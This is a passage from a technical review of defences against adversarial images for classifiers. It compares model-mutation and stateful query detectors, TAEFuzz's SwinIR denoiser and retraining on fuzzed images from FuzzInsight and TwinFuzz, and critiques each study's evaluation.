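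The same experiments compare three kinds of detector on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC scores, using inverted neurons for model mutation.

| Attack | Activation density and model uncertainty | Random changes to the image | Model mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 72.2% | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| JSMA (large changes to a few pixels) | 91.5% | 87.5% | 97.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 92.2% | 83.9% | 92.6% |
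| Gradient sign, transferred from a surrogate | not reported | 92.5% | 87.4% |

No detector is best on every attack. Detectors that change the image worked better on the transferred examples than those that change the model, but the surrogate model was poor, with an accuracy below 50%. On MNIST, detectors that change the model did better, at 97.9% compared with 94.0% for those that change the image.

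### Sequences of similar queries

A service can also compare each query with earlier ones. The Blacklight system does this by computing short fingerprints from segments of each image and flagging a query that shares too many with a past query. This catches attacks that submit many near-copies of one image, but it may also flag a security camera that sends similar frames all day.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second check to reduce such false alarms. Their system first groups similar queries by comparing randomly sampled windows of the images. Sampling works because near-copies match in many places. If two images match in all 100 windows and the system samples 20 from each, the chance of finding no matching pair is below 1%.

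The second check tracks how the model's class probabilities change over time. An attack chooses each query based on the model's earlier answers, so the resulting probabilities depend on earlier ones. Lee and colleagues expect the probabilities for ordinary video frames to be independent. This seems doubtful when a camera films a slowly approaching car, since those probabilities would also drift.

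In tests on four query-based attacks, the new system's detection rate reached 100%, with at most 6% false alarms. The reported figures for earlier systems are 97% and 42%. The system also withstood OARS, an attack that adapts its queries to avoid this kind of detector.

Such a system should detect DeepSearch easily. With 4 × 4 blocks on a CIFAR-10 image, two queries that test different blocks in the same pass may differ in only 32 of 3,072 pixel values. HDA could submit half a million variants of one seed. But Lee and colleagues tested neither attack, and of the four they did test, only SimBA also appears in the DeepSearch comparison.

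Query logs are of little use for detecting transfer attacks, because the attacker submits each finished image to the target only once. Only detectors that work on single images apply to these attacks. If the attacker trained the surrogate on the target's outputs, the log would contain the training queries, but these need not be near-copies of one photograph. A developer who runs DeepHunter or DLFuzz on an in-house model has no reason to hide the queries.

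### Fuzzed images and detectors

None of the fuzzing studies discussed here, including TAEFuzz, FuzzInsight and TwinFuzz, seems to report how often a detector flags its images. Their image-quality scores and success rates do not measure how well the images evade detectors.

*TAEFuzz* has a notable gap here. It argues for transfer attacks partly because frequent queries are easy to detect, but the work it cites for this claim presents a statistical test for adversarial images, not a study of query logs. Such a test could also be run on transferred images.

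The boundary explanation suggests that fuzzed images close to the boundary would be easiest to catch. DeepHunter saves an image at its first change of label, and DeepSearch moves its images back towards the boundary, so both probably produce images with high label change rates. Examples that transfer well may be harder to detect by model mutation, because their wrong label already survives a change of model. TwinFuzz's agreement filter could also make its images harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, transferred examples had the lowest label change rate of the five attacks (22%), though the poor surrogate makes this weak evidence.

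### TAEFuzz's denoiser

Defenders can also try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Ji and colleagues do this with SwinIR, an existing image-restoration network, which they train on fuzzed examples and place in front of the target model.

These examples are so expensive to make that Ji and colleagues attack only 1,000 of their 10,000 training images. For the other 9,000, they use a method called perturbation mixing. For a clean image x and two adversarial examples a and b, made from the originals a₀ and b₀, the mixed image is

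Clip(x + φ·(a − a₀) + (1 − φ)·(b − b₀)).

If the two perturbations change a pixel by +16 and −8, φ = 0.75 gives a change of 12 − 2 = +10. The mixed perturbation always stays within the original L∞ limit. Mixing also weakens the perturbation, since two unrelated perturbations of equal L2 length, mixed at φ = 0.5, produce one about 71% as long. The denoiser may therefore train mostly on perturbations milder than those it will face, depending on how Ji and colleagues choose φ.

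Without a defence, the unseen models' accuracy was about 5% to 16% on TAEFuzz's strongest single-surrogate examples from Inception-v3. With the denoiser, accuracy was above 85% on examples made with one surrogate, above 70% on those made with four, and close to 100% on targeted examples. The denoiser beat NRP, another network that cleans images, by up to 18.3 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.08 points, compared with 4.1 to 10.3 points for NRP and three other image-cleaning methods.

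Ji and colleagues conclude that the denoiser does not depend on specific attacks, but their evidence is fairly narrow. The untargeted tests cover momentum, variance tuning and TAEFuzz's own generator, all combined with the same three image transformations used to make the training examples. The four-surrogate tests also use the same four surrogates as the training examples. Success against a diffusion-based attack, or against examples made on a transformer, would be much better evidence of general protection.

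All the test examples were also made beforehand, for models without a denoiser. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can treat it and the classifier as one longer classifier and compute gradients through both. A high score against old examples shows only that those examples no longer work. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which most published defences proved ineffective under systematic evaluation. TAEFuzz includes no test with an informed attacker, so its 85% and 70% are best read as results against attackers who don't know the denoiser exists.

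### Retraining on FuzzInsight's images

Vekariya and colleagues retrained their classifiers on error-causing fuzzed images found with one coverage measure and tested them on images found with other measures. As described earlier, accuracy on the held-out fuzzed images rose by an average of 77.53 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test sets fell by an average of only 0.37 points.

| Dataset | Fuzzed images, before | Fuzzed images, after | Change on the original test set |
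|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.7% | 89.4% | loss below 1 point |
| House numbers | 7.1% | 68.6% | loss below 1 point |
| Traffic signs | 1.1% | 77.9% | loss of 2.0 to 3.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 85.4% | gain of about 3.6 points |

The 77.53-point gain is so large partly because the fuzzer saves only images that the original model misclassifies, so that model's accuracy on them necessarily starts near zero. A second model with the same design but different starting weights would probably classify some of them correctly without any retraining. Measuring its accuracy would show how much of the gain comes from the fuzzed training data.

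The held-out images are also closely related to the training images. Every run started from the same seeds and used the same kinds of mutation, such as fog, blur and changes in brightness. On CIFAR-100, up to 99.4% of the seeds led to errors, so the training set probably contained another altered version of nearly every photograph in the held-out set. A model can do well on this test by learning what the fuzzer's fog looks like or by memorising the photographs. Neither would help much against a gradient attack, whose perturbations look nothing like fog. Vekariya and colleagues did not test such an attack or fuzz the model again after retraining.

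The result on the original test sets has a related problem, because all the seeds came from those sets. The models were therefore retrained on altered versions of the images later used to measure their accuracy. Vekariya and colleagues call the test sets an independent benchmark because retraining never used the original images, but the overlap could easily explain the rise on CIFAR-100. Taking the seeds from the training set would have avoided this overlap.

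The comparison of seed-selection rules is more informative, because all three rules share these flaws. Retraining on images from TensorFuzz's rule, which repeatedly mutates a few seeds, lowered accuracy on the original test sets by 21 points on average and by 43 on CIFAR-100. Equalized Sampling caused almost no loss on average. Seed variety therefore seems to matter far more for retraining than the choice of coverage measure.

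### TwinFuzz and unfamiliar attacks

Dai and colleagues tested TwinFuzz against attacks other than the one that supplied its seeds. They fine-tuned models that had already had some adversarial training, using fuzzed images equal in number to 10% of the training set. The table shows average accuracy under attack for eleven combinations of dataset and model. In the "same" rows, the fuzzer's seeds came from the attack in that column. In the "different" rows, they came from the iterated gradient sign attack for the DeepFool column and from DeepFool for the other two.

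| Fine-tuning data | DeepFool | Iterated gradient sign | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| DeepXplore, same | 24.5% | 24.3% | 23.8% |
| DLFuzz, same | 25.8% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| ADAPT, same | 34.8% | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| RobOT, same | 46.9% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| RobOT, different | 36.2% | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| TwinFuzz, same | 65.8% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| TwinFuzz, different | 53.6% | 60.7% | 59.8% |

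On unfamiliar attacks, TwinFuzz's models gained 25.0, 12.6 and 14.3 points over the starting models. They did 6 to 12 points worse than when the seeds came from the same attack, so part of the protection was specific to that attack. RobOT's gains on unfamiliar attacks nearly vanished, except against DeepFool. Fine-tuning on images from DeepXplore or DLFuzz made the models less accurate under all three attacks, so it isn't safe to assume that every fuzzed image makes useful training data.

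Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly, by 0.05 to 1.61 points compared with the original models. Two models trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches gained only 0.4 to 3.7 points on attacked images of art paintings, a style absent from their training.

These models had already been adversarially trained with projected gradient descent and single gradient sign steps, so the iterated gradient sign and momentum attacks were not entirely new. DeepFool is the more demanding test, and TwinFuzz's largest gain came there. But DeepFool normally keeps changing an image until the model under attack misclassifies it, so an accuracy of 53.6% suggests that Dai and colleagues either limited the attack or made the test images on an earlier version of the model. They don't say which. If they used an earlier version, the table measures how well old examples transfer to the retrained model. Running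 each attack afresh on the retrained models would show how well those models resist an attacker who has access to them.
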